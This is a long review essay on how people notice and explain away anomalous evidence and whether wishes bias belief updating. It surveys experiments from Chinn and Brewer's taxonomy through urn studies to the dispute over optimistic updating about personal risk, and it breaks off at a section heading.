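Someone who notices a mismatch can still dispose of it too easily. Chinn and Brewer (1993), in *Factors that Influence How People Respond to Anomalous Data*, list seven ways in which people respond to data that contradict their theory. Suppose a woman believes that a meteor wiped out the dinosaurs within a few years, and then reads that the layer of clay marking their extinction took 10,000 years to form. She could

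1. ignore the report;
2. reject it, for example by saying that the scientists made a mistake in their dating;
3. say that her theory is about dinosaurs and was never meant to explain clay;
4. admit that she can't explain the clay yet, but expect that someone will;
5. accept the figure but reinterpret it, for example by supposing that later floods disturbed the clay;
6. make a small change to her theory, such as adding a second meteor;
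7. give up the theory.

Only the last two change what she believes about the extinction. In *An Empirical Test of a Taxonomy of Responses to Anomalous Data in Science*, Chinn and Brewer (1998) later added an eighth response, being unsure whether the data are valid. This is close to what rationalists recommend as a first step, provided the person then tries to find out.

Each of these responses can be reasonable. Rejecting the report is sensible if the dating was careless, and even waiting for someone else to explain it makes sense if the theory has a good record. To judge a response, we need to know whether the person would have accepted equally good data that supported the theory.

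In the 1993 experiment, 64 undergraduates read about the meteor theory and seven pieces of evidence for it, then one finding that contradicted the theory. Some read a weak version of the finding, in which, for example, two scientists had examined the clay at a single site. Others read a strong version, in which many scientists around the world had used two independent methods and reached the same result. The students rated the strong version hardly more believable, at 5.6 out of 10 compared with 5.4 for the weak one. Seven of the 16 who rejected the strong version criticised only one of the two methods.

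Belief in the meteor theory fell by less than one point out of ten. A small drop may have been reasonable, since the students had just read seven arguments for the theory. Their failure to distinguish a single study from a worldwide effort is harder to justify, because the two should have had very different likelihood ratios.

Chinn and Brewer also expected students to give up the meteor theory more readily if they had read about an alternative, that volcanoes caused the extinctions, but reading about it made no difference. They suggest that most undergraduates feel no pressing need to explain the extinctions, so they do not hold on to a theory just because they have no other. In an earlier study by Burbules and Linn, many adolescents still believed that an object's weight determines how much water it displaces after experiments that contradicted this. They changed their minds when someone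 told them the correct principle.

An explanation that comes to mind too early can also make a better one harder to find. *Magic and cognition*, a 2026 review of 55 studies that used magic tricks to study the mind, reports that spectators can become fixed on a wrong explanation of how a trick works.

### Unexpected results in the laboratory

Working scientists have stronger reasons than undergraduates to explain an anomaly. Fugelsang, Stein and colleagues (2004), in *Theory and Data Interactions of the Scientific Mind*, analysed recordings of 12 weekly meetings at three leading molecular biology laboratories. The scientists discussed 417 results, of which 223 did not match their predictions. At first they blamed the method for 196 of these, suggesting, for example, that they had incubated a sample at the wrong temperature. They considered a theoretical explanation for only 27.

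The scientists followed up 154 of the unexpected results, and 84 of them occurred again. This time the scientists offered theoretical explanations for 51 and blamed the method for the other 33.

Blaming the method 88 percent of the time need not be a bias. Suppose a wrong theory causes one unexpected result in three, and a faulty method causes the rest. A scientist who always names the more probable cause will blame the method every time. Suppose also that when the experiment is repeated, the result always recurs if the theory is wrong, but only one time in three if the method was at fault. Then 56 percent of unexpected results will recur, close to the 55 percent in the laboratories. When one does, the probability that the theory is wrong rises to 60 percent, so the same scientist will now blame the theory. These figures are invented, but they fit what the scientists said in interviews, that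 they knew how often experiments go wrong for technical reasons.

The scientists' response to expected results is more worrying, because they usually went straight on to the next experiment. A wrong temperature can also produce the result a scientist was hoping for, and nobody would then look for the mistake. The job applicant who investigates oddities only in rejections checks in the same one-sided way. But an unexpected result is not always unwelcome, and the researchers did not record what the scientists hoped to find.

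In *How Scientists Reason*, Baker (1994) likewise found that members of an immunology laboratory reasoned more about unexpected findings than expected ones. In both studies, the scientists had made predictions and met regularly with colleagues to compare those predictions with the data, so noticing a mismatch was fairly easy. The meetings show what people do after they notice a mismatch, in a setting designed to help them.

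Fugelsang and colleagues also simulated this process with 32 adults. Participants read that a red pill either had or lacked a plausible way of improving mood, then saw the results for 40 patients one by one. After 10, 20 and 30 patients, the results had less influence on participants' ratings when the pill had no plausible way of working. After 40, the difference was no longer statistically significant. Like the scientists, the participants seemed to discount unexpected data at first and take them more seriously as more came in.

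### Surprise and learning

When the evidence comes as simple numbers, people can be quite good at deciding how much a surprise should change their minds. In 2012, Matthew Nassar and colleagues had people predict the next number in a series. The numbers varied around an average, which occasionally jumped to a new value without warning. The researchers measured a learning rate, which is how far people moved their prediction as a fraction of their last error:

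new prediction = old prediction + learning rate × (number observed − old prediction)

If a woman predicts 100, sees 120 and next predicts 105, her learning rate is one quarter. The rate should be low after a moderate error, which is probably due to chance, but close to 1 after a huge error, because the average has probably jumped and the old numbers no longer help much in predicting new ones.

People learned faster after a real jump, as this reasoning recommends, though not perfectly. Their pupils widened briefly when a number suggested that the average had changed, and pupil size helped predict how much they would revise their next guess. But when the researchers changed people's pupil size by means unrelated to the numbers, the learning rate changed too. The bodily state that goes with surprise can therefore affect how much people learn even when the evidence does not justify it.

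In 2013, Jill O'Reilly and colleagues separated surprise from belief revision. Participants looked at targets that usually appeared in a predictable part of a screen. When a target appeared elsewhere, participants could tell from its colour whether it was a one-off or a sign that later targets would appear there too. Both kinds of target were surprising, but only the second gave participants a reason to change their expectations. Surprise was associated with slower eye movements and with activity in part of the parietal cortex, towards the back of the brain. Revising expectations was associated with activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, nearer the front.

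Both tasks are much simpler than ordinary life. Participants knew that the average might jump or what the colours meant, so they already knew the right explanation was possible. They had to decide how much to learn from a surprise, whereas Yudkowsky had to think of the possibility that a stranger was lying.

Munnich and Ranney study surprise at facts about society. In their typical procedure, people estimate a statistic, such as a country's immigration rate, and say what they would like it to be. They then learn the true figure and get a chance to revise their preference, which they sometimes do when the figure surprises them. This task is closer to everyday belief, but the researchers supply the correct answer and draw attention to it. A changed preference also reflects a person's values, so it can't be scored for accuracy like a forecast.

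### Attempts to train the skill

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) illustrates the skill of noticing confusion with a detective who climbs through an open window on a rainy day and starts reading the papers on the desk. She realises that the papers should be wet unless someone has only just opened the window, and steps aside as a club swings at her head. CFAR admits that it is "hard to train well-calibrated confusion". It taught techniques for noticing confusion at its workshops, and in 2013 it began sending newsletter subscribers a checklist of habits, starting with those that help people notice when they are confused.

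CFAR has also surveyed participants before a workshop and again about a year later. Participants reported improvements in several areas, including their well-being and their approach to work. But the survey had no comparison group and did not test whether people had become better at noticing confusion.

Rationalists have suggested several exercises to practise alone. *Naturalist Collection* recommends choosing an experience and tapping one's leg whenever it occurs. *Scaffolding for “Noticing Metacognition”* suggests playing a puzzle video game and tallying several mental states, including surprise, confusion and the thought "huh, that's a little odd". Once tallying becomes routine, the player also writes down exactly what is confusing and treats it as a separate puzzle. The author believes that several years of such practice have helped, for example in finding errors in computer code, but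 concedes that this is hard to prove and that "it's easy to delude yourself about this sort of thing".

LessWrong's *Noticing*, an index of posts on the subject, includes an attempt to measure progress. In February 2014, a user called whales described a five-week self-experiment based on a cognitive behavioural therapy technique in which patients count how often they have a certain thought. Whales pressed a button on a phone whenever two of their beliefs seemed to conflict. Merely not understanding something did not count, nor did a conflict they had already resolved before pressing the button. They also tried to keep their working hours and reading constant, so that there would be about as much to be confused by each week.

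The total was 150 presses in 35 days, or about four a day. By the third week, the weekly average had risen by more than whales had expected from chance, and it stayed up. Whales first calculated a 0.4 percent probability of such a rise if nothing had changed. A commenter pointed out that the calculation treated the first week's average as exact. In the commenter's simulation the probability was about 8 percent, and whales accepted the correction.

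Even a clear rise in the count would have been hard to interpret. Whales might have become better at noticing conflicts, better at remembering the button, or more willing to count doubtful cases. Whales also admitted that wanting a better-looking post could have raised the count. Because the count omits the conflicts Whales missed, it can't show what share Whales caught.

The most encouraging result was that every confusion whales counted turned out to be important. Noticing one of them saved a batch of biscuits from a recipe with the wrong baking time. But whales judged importance after counting each confusion, and had already excluded any that were easy to resolve. One person's record is also far too little to support a reader's conclusion that no confusion is irrelevant. Conflicts in a scientist's own data and reading may also be more reliable signs of trouble than a vague unease about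 what someone else says.

Writing down a prediction first is simpler and addresses a different part of the problem, hindsight bias. Someone who learns the outcome first may feel that she knew it all along, and so feel no surprise. Munnich and Ranney argue that considering alternative outcomes before learning the answer can help overcome this. If Yudkowsky had written that paramedics take 99 percent of men with chest pains to hospital, he would have found it harder to decide a minute later that paramedics often leave such men at home. But a written prediction can't help with events that nobody thought to predict, and it doesn't stop anyone from explaining away the result.

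No controlled trial appears to have tested whether training makes people better at noticing confusion. Randomised trials of training for forecasters measure forecast accuracy, which also depends on many other skills. The studies of trick cards and faulty questions suggest that people are more likely to notice an error when they have recently met others or when errors are common. Perhaps this is only because they expect more errors, and the benefit might fade once most of the reports they meet are true again.

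A useful trial would have to count false alarms as well as successes. Suppose ten out of 100 reports are false, and before training someone questions three of the false ones and two of the true ones. If they question six false reports and still only two true ones after training, they have become more discerning, but if they question six false reports and 40 true ones, they have mainly become more suspicious. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people to the training or to some other course, then planting errors in their ordinary reading material weeks later without warning them to look.

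## Laboratory tests of wishful updating

Researchers have tested how much wishes affect beliefs more often than how well people notice confusion, but the results on wishes conflict. Krizan and Windschitl's 2007 review included only experiments that varied how much people wanted an outcome they could not influence. They judged the evidence for a desirability bias to be surprisingly thin and the results mixed.

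According to Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2024), in *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, the review found a bias when people had to predict which outcome would happen, but not when they stated a probability or their confidence. Someone who has to name the colour of the next card from a pack that is half red and half black can name the colour that would win her money without thinking it more likely than the other. Windschitl and Miller, in *The desirability bias in predictions under aleatory and epistemic uncertainty*, report that wishes influenced predictions more when the evidence for each outcome was about equally strong. Favouring the desired outcome also reduces accuracy least in those cases.

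Krizan and Windschitl suggest why forecasts might show less bias than other judgments. A person who forecasts that she will win knows she may soon be proved wrong and disappointed, but if she decides that a test she failed was unfair, she is unlikely to be proved wrong.

### Urns, paid reports and separate weights

Economists often use urns to measure degrees of belief instead of guesses. For example, one urn might hold five blue balls and three red, and another three blue and five red. A computer picks an urn with a probability that the participant knows, then draws balls from it, putting each one back. After each draw, the participant says how likely it is that the computer picked the mostly blue urn, and a proper scoring rule sets her pay. To give her a wish, the researcher also promises her £10 if the computer picked the mostly blue urn and 10p if it picked the other. A blue ball is then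 good news, and a red ball is equally strong bad news. The researcher can calculate the right answer exactly, which is impossible when people estimate their own risk of cancer or burglary.

Researchers then estimate how much weight people give to good news (g), to bad news (b) and to their earlier belief (a):

after good news: log posterior odds = a × log prior odds + g × log likelihood ratio

after bad news: log posterior odds = a × log prior odds + b × log likelihood ratio

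All three weights equal 1 for someone who follows Bayes's rule. A blue ball has a likelihood ratio of 5/3, so it should raise a person's belief from 50 percent to 62.5 percent. If g is 2, she treats one blue ball as two, and her belief rises to 74 percent. If g is 1/2, it rises only to 56 percent.

Wishful updating makes g larger than b. If the participant multiplied her odds by a wish factor of 1.1 after every ball, g would be 1.19 and b would be 0.81. But if she inflated her odds once, before the first draw, and then responded correctly to every ball, both weights would be 1 and the regression would not reveal the effect of her wish. To detect this initial bias, researchers have to compare her beliefs with those of people who have the same information but no stake in the answer.

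Paying participants for accuracy can also hide wishful thinking. A cautious participant who will get £10 if the urn is mostly blue may report a lower probability of this than she believes, so that she earns more for accuracy if she doesn't get the £10. This hedging can make a wishful person look neutral or even pessimistic.

### Errors that have nothing to do with wishes

People misjudge evidence even when they don't care about the answer. In a demonstration from the 1960s, the psychologist Ward Edwards described two bags, one with 700 red chips and 300 blue, the other with 300 red and 700 blue. Someone picks a bag at random and draws 12 chips, putting each one back before drawing the next. Eight are red and four are blue. The probability that the bag is the mostly red one is 97 percent, but people typically say between 70 and 80 percent. An answer of 75 percent gives the evidence about a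 third of the weight it should have.

Psychologists call this conservatism. In 2019 the economist Daniel Benjamin reviewed decades of such experiments and concluded that people usually infer too little from evidence. Augenblick, Eben Lazarus and Michael Thaler have since found that people respond too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence, perhaps because they know which way to revise their beliefs but not how far, and so revise them moderately in both cases.

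Overreacting to weak evidence and underreacting to strong evidence can look like wishful updating. Suppose the job applicant hears a vague compliment with a likelihood ratio of 1.2 and treats it as 1.5. She then hears bad news that should divide her odds by nine, but she divides them by four. On a log scale, she has given the good news 2.2 times its proper weight and the bad news 0.6 times. But she might have made the same errors about a stranger's application, because the good news was weak evidence and the bad news was strong. A fair test needs good and bad news of equal strength, and preferably a neutral topic for comparison.

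Coutts (2018), in *Good news and bad news are still news*, asked participants some questions about themselves, some that affected how much money they would get, and some neutral questions that did neither. Updating was conservative and asymmetric on all three kinds, and Coutts found no difference between the neutral questions and the others. The conservatism came from participants who did not change their answer at all. The asymmetry depended on the sequence of signals participants had received, which Coutts treats as a form of confirmation bias. Without the neutral questions, one could easily have mistaken this asymmetry for an effect of wishes.

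### News about oneself

The best-known evidence for wishful updating concerns intelligence and looks. In 2011, the economists David Eil and Justin Rao ranked people in groups of ten on one of these qualities, then told each person whether they ranked above or below another, randomly chosen member of their group. Participants responded to good news roughly as Bayes's rule requires, but less to bad news. In a 2022 study, Markus Möbius and colleagues had 656 students take a short IQ quiz and estimate their chance of being in the top half. Each student then received four messages, each with a 75 percent chance of being correct. The students gave too little weight to all the messages, and even less to the unfavourable ones. The asymmetry was weaker when they judged a robot's performance.

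Other similar studies found no asymmetry, and in 2011 Seda Ertac found a stronger response to bad news. In *Belief-Based Utility and Signal Interpretation*, Kozakiewicz (2024) tried to find out why the results vary, using an experiment designed to provoke a strong reaction. Participants took a 29-question IQ test, and Kozakiewicz ranked them from 1 (the top tenth) to 10 by comparing them with 300 people who had taken it earlier. For each participant, a computer then picked one of two boxes with equal probability and showed a number drawn from it. One box held the numbers 1 to 10, and the other held ten copies of the participant's own rank. Participants estimated how likely it was that the number came from the second box and so revealed their rank.

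If a participant gave herself a probability p of having the rank shown, the right answer was

p / (p + 0.1)

A woman who thought she had a 30 percent chance of being in third place should be 75 percent sure that a 3 was her real rank, while someone who gave that rank a 10 percent chance should be only 50 percent sure. Confident people therefore have good reason to trust a flattering number more, and a fair test has to allow for this.

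Kozakiewicz recorded participants' beliefs about their rank beforehand and had a second group judge all ten numbers hypothetically. People who actually saw a 1, 2 or 3 thought their number was about 10 percentage points more likely to be their own rank than people who saw a worse number did. The hypothetical group showed no such difference. Near even odds, a 10-point difference corresponds to a wish factor of about 1.5.

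This supports the advice to write down what a piece of evidence would mean before it arrives. The job applicant who decides on Thursday how much hearing nothing on Friday should lower her hopes is judging hypothetical news, as the second group did. The experiment doesn't show that she will stick to her decision on Friday, because no participant judged the news in advance and then received it.

Wishful updating may also depend on when people expect to learn the truth. In 2022, Christoph Drobner found optimistic updating among participants who did not expect to learn the answer soon, but no bias among those who expected to learn it immediately. Kozakiewicz's participants knew that they would wait a week for their results, so they could enjoy a flattering belief in the meantime. Drobner's finding also fits Krizan and Windschitl's suggestion that people restrain their optimism when they will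 soon learn whether they were right.

Wishes may also bias beliefs after the update. In an experiment that Florian Zimmermann published in 2020, people initially adjusted their beliefs similarly after favourable and unfavourable feedback on an intelligence test. A month later, the favourable feedback still influenced their beliefs, but the effect of the unfavourable feedback had faded, and they remembered it less well. Paying people for accuracy reduced the bias. An experiment that ends after an hour would miss this kind of wishful thinking. People would also struggle to notice it in themselves, because they could apply Bayes's rule perfectly to everything they remembered.

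### Money and good news about the world

If people are drawn to any pleasant belief, a financial stake should be enough to bias them. The economist Kai Barron tested this in 2021 with 222 participants in London and Berlin, using the two urns described above. Some participants would get the same small payment whichever urn the computer had picked, while others would get £10 for one urn and 10p for the other. To correct for the insurance problem, Barron also asked people to report probabilities they already knew, such as the chance that a random number from 1 to 100 would be no higher than 75. He used these reports to measure how far the payments distorted each person's answers.

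Among participants with £10 at stake, the corrected weights on good and bad news were all between 1.02 and 1.14, and the difference between good and bad news was not statistically significant. Barron also compared people who had the same information but different stakes, or for whom the same evidence was good news in one case and bad in another. None of these 45 comparisons was significant either. Barron found no sizeable group of optimists or pessimists whose biases could have cancelled out in the average. The corrected weights are much higher than the one third in Edwards's demonstration, as Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler's finding would suggest, because one ball from Barron's urns is far weaker evidence than twelve chips from Edwards's bags.

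Guy Mayraz had reported a different result in 2011, in an unpublished study that gave people a stake in whether a price would be high or low. Their forecasts leaned towards the price that would pay them more, especially when they were more uncertain. But other researchers who repeated the study found a tendency towards pessimism.

Thaler (2024), in *Good News Is Not a Sufficient Condition for Motivated Reasoning*, examined how people respond to good news that brings them no personal gain. One question asked what percentage of children with a certain form of leukaemia survive for at least five years. Participants each gave a figure they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. They then read a message saying either that the true figure was higher or that it was lower, from a source that was either always right or always wrong. By their own estimates, either kind of source was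 equally likely to send either message, so neither message was a reason to trust the source more.

The 1,521 participants made 5,692 such judgments. On average, they gave good news a 57.5 percent chance of being true and bad news a 57.8 percent chance. After adjusting for other differences, Thaler found that people trusted good news 0.2 percentage points less than bad news, with a standard error of 0.7. The same method did detect bias on other subjects. People trusted a message 8.5 points more if it said they had done better on the earlier questions than they thought, and 5.3 points more if it suited their political party.

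Thaler also surveyed people, most of whom expected good news about the world to make others happier but not to bias their judgment. Thaler concludes that the pleasure of a belief is not enough to distort updating, and that a belief may need some other use, such as protecting self-image or helping to persuade others. This would explain why people favour flattering news about their intelligence, but it doesn't easily explain why they would deceive themselves about an electric shock, which has nothing to do with self-image or persuasion.

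### Threats and unclear evidence

Engelmann and colleagues ran five experiments with 1,714 people to test whether fear produces wishful thinking. In the first, participants saw a striped patch for 150 milliseconds and said whether it tilted left or right. One direction meant a one-in-three chance of an electric shock within eight seconds, and the other meant no shock. The direction linked to the shock changed during the experiment. Answers had no effect on the shock, and participants earned more by answering correctly.

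The next three experiments replaced the shock with a loss of money. The last column gives the share of correct answers for safe patterns minus the share for threatening ones.

| Experiment | Participants | What they judged | Threat | Difference in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | Tilt of one patch | Electric shock | 4.1 points |
| 2 | 221 | Tilt of one patch | Losing 10p or £5 | 16.5 points |
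| 3 | 426 | Overall tilt of eight patches | Losing £1 | 4.3 points |
| 4 | 407 | Whether more of 100 dots were red or blue | Losing £1 | 8.5 points |

Across the four experiments, people correctly identified 78.1 percent of safe patterns and 69.8 percent of threatening ones. If half the patterns were threatening, participants would have reported a threat 46 percent of the time instead of 50, a shift of about 4 points towards the welcome answer. People who leaned that way in one half of the trials tended to do so in the other half, so the bias seems to be fairly stable in each person.

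In all four experiments, the bias was larger when the pattern was harder to judge. In the first, it was about 8 points for the hardest patterns and about 2.5 for the others. The fifth experiment, with 600 people, presented the money as either a loss or a gain. The bias appeared again for losses, but people were slightly pessimistic when the money was a gain. Engelmann and colleagues suggest that earlier laboratory studies had mixed results because nearly all offered gains.

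Before the experiments, Engelmann and colleagues derived a formula from the idea, also found in Brunnermeier and Parker's model, that people balance the comfort of a false belief against its cost:

bias = 2σqZ / (M + 2λ)

Here σ is how much the person suffers from dread, q is the chance of a shock if the pattern is threatening, and Z is how bad the shock would be. M is the prize for accuracy, and λ is how hard it is for her to deceive herself, which increases as the pattern becomes clearer. The bias should therefore shrink as the pattern becomes clearer or the prize grows, and grow as the shock gets worse.

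The experiments gave good support only to the prediction about clarity. In the first three, prizes up to 200 times larger did not reduce the bias. Raising the loss from 10p to £5 made people more anxious but did not significantly increase the bias. In the fourth experiment, where people had up to 40 seconds to study the dots, a larger prize reduced the bias among those who worked harder and became more accurate. Money may therefore help by making people look more carefully rather than by making them weigh the cost of a comforting mistake.

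In the second, third and fourth experiments, participants only had to choose an answer, so the bias may reflect how they guessed rather than what they believed. Like the card player, someone who has no idea which way a patch tilted loses nothing by choosing the safe answer. Hard patterns produce more such guesses, and a larger prize gives someone who is guessing no reason to choose differently. This objection is weaker for the first experiment, which also paid people to report how confident they were and found a bias of similar size in those reports. On average, participants gave a probability of 48.6 percent to having seen a threatening pattern, when the true rate was 50. Someone who knew the true rate and updated correctly would average 50 percent, by the conservation of expected evidence. The strongest evidence that fear changed degrees of belief, and not only guesses, therefore comes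 from the smallest experiment, although Engelmann and colleagues repeated its main result with 50 more people.

### Doubting an unwelcome test

In the urn experiments, nobody can mistake a blue ball for a red one or question how many of each an urn holds. In ordinary life, people can misread evidence, dispute how strongly it supports a conclusion, or accept that it is unfavourable but decide that its source is unreliable.

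In 1992, the psychologists Peter Ditto and David Lopez had students test their own saliva with a strip of paper, supposedly to find out whether they lacked an enzyme and might develop pancreatic disease later in life. The strip never changed colour. Some students believed this meant they were healthy, and others believed it meant they lacked the enzyme. The second group took longer to accept that the test was finished and were more likely to repeat it. They selectively kept looking for evidence, in the way Yudkowsky describes.

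Some of that doubt may have been reasonable. Suppose a student thinks that 5 percent of people lack the enzyme and that the test is right 90 percent of the time, whether or not a person has it. Her chance of lacking the enzyme is 0.6 percent after a favourable result and 32 percent after an unfavourable one. A second test could change her estimate much more in the unfavourable case, so even someone with no fear of disease would repeat the test more often after an unfavourable result. To isolate the effect of the wish, researchers need to make the welcome and unwelcome results equally surprising.

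*Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs* (Qiao, 2026) describes several more recent experiments that studied similar excuses with known probabilities. Coutts, Gerhards and Murad gave people feedback that depended on both their own performance and a teammate's. People distorted their beliefs about both in ways that protected their view of their own ability. Avtar and Ballyk showed participants messages about themselves and asked which of two sources had sent each one. Participants tended to attribute flattering messages to the more informative source, especially when knowing the source mattered more for interpreting the message.

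### When two explanations compete

Qiao's own experiment examined both wishful thinking and the choice between explanations. It used two carts, each carrying an urn marked X and an urn marked Y. The computer chose X or Y, tossed a fair coin to choose the cart, and drew a ball from the urn with that letter on that cart. Participants saw only the ball's colour and estimated how likely the ball was to have come from an X urn. The two carts are rival models of what the colour means, because a purple ball suggests X on one cart and Y on the other.

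In one of the nine problems, X and Y were equally likely at the start and the urns held these shares of purple balls:

| | Urn X | Urn Y | Chance of purple | Probability of X after purple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart A | 70% | 25% | 47.5% | 74% |
| Cart B | 35% | 85% | 60% | 29% |

Suppose the ball is purple. Someone who follows Bayes's rule averages the last column, giving cart B somewhat more weight because it made purple more likely, and arrives at 49 percent. Someone who uses only the best-fitting model, cart B, arrives at 29 percent.

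A wish to have drawn from an X urn affects these two people differently. Qiao assumes that the wish makes evidence seem more probable if the ball came from an X urn, which multiplies the odds of X by a wish factor. This also makes cart A look like a better explanation of the purple ball, since most of the balls in its X urn are purple. In this problem, a factor above 12/7, or about 1.71, makes cart A seem to fit better than cart B.

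| Wish factor | Belief in X of someone who averages | Belief in X of someone who picks the best fit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no wish) | 49% | 29% |
| 1.7 | 62% | 41% |
| 1.75 | 63% | 83% |

If a person averages the models, her confidence changes smoothly as the wish grows stronger, but if she picks one model, it jumps from 41 to 83 percent when the wish becomes very slightly stronger. After picking one, she can still honestly say that she believes the explanation she thinks fits best.

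Qiao tested this with 193 students at Purdue University, who each judged 54 draws. In one block of 27, they received 5 tokens whichever urn the ball came from. In the other, they received 25 tokens for X and 5 for Y. Qiao used the answers from the first block, where nobody had a reason to prefer X, to classify 132 students as averaging across the carts, 33 as picking the best fit, and 28 as sticking to the initial probability.

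The higher payment for X raised the reported probability of X by 1.7 points overall. The increase was 8.4 points among the 33 students who picked the best-fitting model and 0.5 points, too small to distinguish from zero, among those who averaged. The first group therefore accounts for most of the overall effect. Near even odds, the two increases correspond to wish factors of about 1.4 and 1.02. An extra 20 tokens on each draw, worth only about 13 cents, was enough to move the students who picked one model.

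The difference between the groups held up in several checks. Among the 91 students who did the neutral block first, the effect was still 6.5 points larger for those who picked the best fit. Qiao classified students in that block, and these 91 had not yet seen the unequal payments, which might have given them a preference for X. When Qiao allowed for some groups answering more erratically than others, 63 students counted as picking the best fit, and the effects were 4.9 points for them and 0.1 for those who averaged.

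The evidence that students switched models is weaker. In the problem above, seven students had neutral answers very close to those of someone who picks the cart that fits best. With more money on X, six of the seven jumped to answers close to what the other cart implied. If switching causes the bias, the bias should also be larger in problems where a smaller wish is enough to change which cart seems to fit. The estimates were in that direction but were not statistically significant, and Qiao never asked students which cart they had in mind.

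The job applicant faced a similar choice between two explanations for her rejection email, a change of mind or a clerk's mistake. If she keeps both in mind, a wish factor a little above 4 raises her probability of a mistake to just over 50 percent. If she believes only the explanation that seems more likely, the same wish makes her certain it was a mistake.

This suggests, but doesn't establish, that keeping a second explanation in mind protects people from their wishes. Qiao did not assign students to a method, and those who picked one model may have differed in other ways. Their answers were also more extreme in a problem where the two carts were identical, so both methods gave the same result. Qiao proposes testing whether encouraging people to weigh several models would reduce the bias. The share of people at risk may vary from task to task. In a similar experiment without wishes, Chiara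 Aina and Florian Schneider found that the most common method was giving all the weight to the best-fitting model.

### Why the results differ

Some of the conditions that seem to affect bias have direct support, because researchers varied them within individual studies. People showed more bias when a pattern was hard to see, when they faced a loss instead of a gain, when they did not expect the answer soon, and when news about their intelligence was real instead of imagined. Most of these findings come from one research team each, and the finding about hard-to-see patterns is open to the objection about guessing.

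Evidence can also be ambiguous in different ways, with different effects. In Engelmann and colleagues' experiments, people were unsure what they had seen. In a 2025 experiment by Hu and Papadokonstantaki, which Qiao describes, people knew what the feedback about themselves said but not always how accurate it was. Their updating was most asymmetric when they knew the accuracy, and showed no asymmetry when the accuracy was ambiguous. In another experiment that Qiao cites, people responded less to reports from sources of uncertain accuracy, especially when the news was good. People may be more prone to wishful updating when they have to interpret unclear evidence themselves, but more cautious when they have to rely on someone else. Nobody seems to have tested this directly.

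Other explanations rest on comparisons between studies that differ in many ways. Barron considers whether the results depend on the number of possible answers or on whether people form their own prior, and finds conflicting results within each type of study. Kozakiewicz suggests that news about a small sum of money matters too little to produce a bias, whereas intelligence affects everything a person will earn. But Coutts raised the stakes to as much as 80 dollars without finding any effect, and Qiao found one with 13 cents.

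The effect of timing is also uncertain outside Drobner's experiment. In the study by Engelmann and colleagues, participants waited at most eight seconds for a shock and still showed a bias. But two out of three threatening patterns brought no shock, so participants usually did not find out whether they had been right.

Most of these experiments also show people all the evidence they will get. Strueder, Looi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Predictions Under Uncertainty*, had people predict the colour of a randomly chosen square in a grid, which was either fully visible or hidden until they uncovered it. They conclude that searching for evidence can both support and restrain a wishful prediction. An applicant who chooses which enquiries to make has an opportunity for bias that she would not have if handed a fixed number of coloured balls.

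## The dispute over optimistic estimates of personal risk

Researchers can't calculate an exact right answer in studies of personal risk, as they can in the urn experiments, because people know things about themselves that the researchers don't. Since 2011, psychologists have disagreed about whether people respond more to good news about their own risks than to bad news. Much of the argument is about how an unbiased person would respond.

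### The life-event task

Sharot, Korn and Dolan (2011), in *How unrealistic optimism is maintained in the face of reality*, asked 19 young adults to estimate their chances of suffering each of 80 misfortunes, such as car theft or Parkinson's disease. After each estimate, participants saw how often the misfortune happens to people in similar circumstances. They then went through the list again and gave new estimates. An average cancer risk of 30 percent was good news for a participant who had estimated 40 percent, but bad news for one who had estimated 10 percent.

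Fifteen of the 19 participants changed their estimates more after good news than after bad. The size of their errors also had less effect on the change when the news was bad. Participants lowered their estimates by about 7 points for every 10 points they had overestimated a risk, but raised them by only about 3 for every 10 points they had underestimated one. All 19 showed this weaker effect after bad news.

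Sharot, Korn and Dolan ruled out several simple explanations. Participants remembered good and bad news equally well. In half the trials they estimated the chance that the misfortune would not happen, so a preference for small numbers could not explain the result. The averages lay between 10 and 70 percent, and participants believed the possible range was 3 to 77, which left as much room to guess too high as too low. But the researchers compared responses to good and bad news without working out what either response should have been.

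### How an unbiased person can look optimistic

Shah, Harris and colleagues (2016), in *A pessimistic view of optimistic belief updating*, argued that the asymmetry is a statistical artefact, meaning that the method can produce it even when people update correctly. The average risk is not the right answer for someone who knows that she differs from the average. Suppose a woman has strong locks and a dog, and this is half as likely to be true of people who will be burgled as of people who won't. Her own risk then follows from Bayes's rule:

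odds of her being burgled = odds for the average person × ½

The table shows how she should revise her estimate on learning that the average risk is 30 percent, depending on what she had thought the average was. A minus sign means her estimate moves away from 30 percent.

| Average she had assumed | Her first estimate for herself | Her second estimate | How the task classifies the news | Recorded response |
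|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33% | 18% | good | 16 points |
| 40% | 25% | 18% | bad | −7 points |
| 10% | 5% | 18% | bad | 12 points |

In the second row, she had thought burglary more common than it is, so the news was good and she was right to lower her estimate. But the task compares the 30 percent with her 25 percent estimate for herself, so it classifies the news as bad and her response as a change in the wrong direction. Over the three rows, she seems to respond by 16 points to good news and by an average of less than 3 points to bad news, although she followed Bayes's rule every time.

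A smaller asymmetry remains without the second row. Her estimate of the average was off by 20 points in both other cases, but she moves 16 points after the good news and 12 after the bad. Probabilities cannot fall below zero, so halving the odds takes 17 points off a risk of 50 percent but only 5 off a risk of 10 percent. If she lived on a dangerous street and had to double the odds instead, she would move 28 points after the bad news and 21 after the good.

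Rare misfortunes create another imbalance. Someone can underestimate a 10 percent risk by at most 10 points but overestimate it by up to 90. If people guessed at random between 0 and 100 percent and then moved halfway to a true average of 30, they would lower their overestimates by 17.5 points on average and raise their underestimates by 7.5. The 2011 experiment used a limited range to prevent this imbalance, but that does not correct for what people know about themselves.

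Shah and colleagues ran five experiments and found no evidence of optimistic updating. They used several methods of analysis, but thought they all had important weaknesses and concluded that no robust test yet existed. Some of the experiments included pleasant events, which help to separate the two explanations. A wishful person should raise her estimate of the chance of a pleasant event more readily than she lowers it. Participants did the opposite, so they seemed to lower their estimates more readily whether the event was pleasant or unpleasant.

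Some of the same critics doubt the older finding that people think misfortunes are less likely to happen to themselves than to others. If one person in 20 will get a disease and everyone knows their own fate, 19 out of 20 can truthfully say that their risk is below average. *Unrealistic comparative optimism* (Harris, de Molière and colleagues, 2017) controlled for statistical artefacts like this one in five studies and found no remaining optimism. In two of the studies, people overestimated the chance of severe outcomes relative to neutral ones.

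### The replies of 2017

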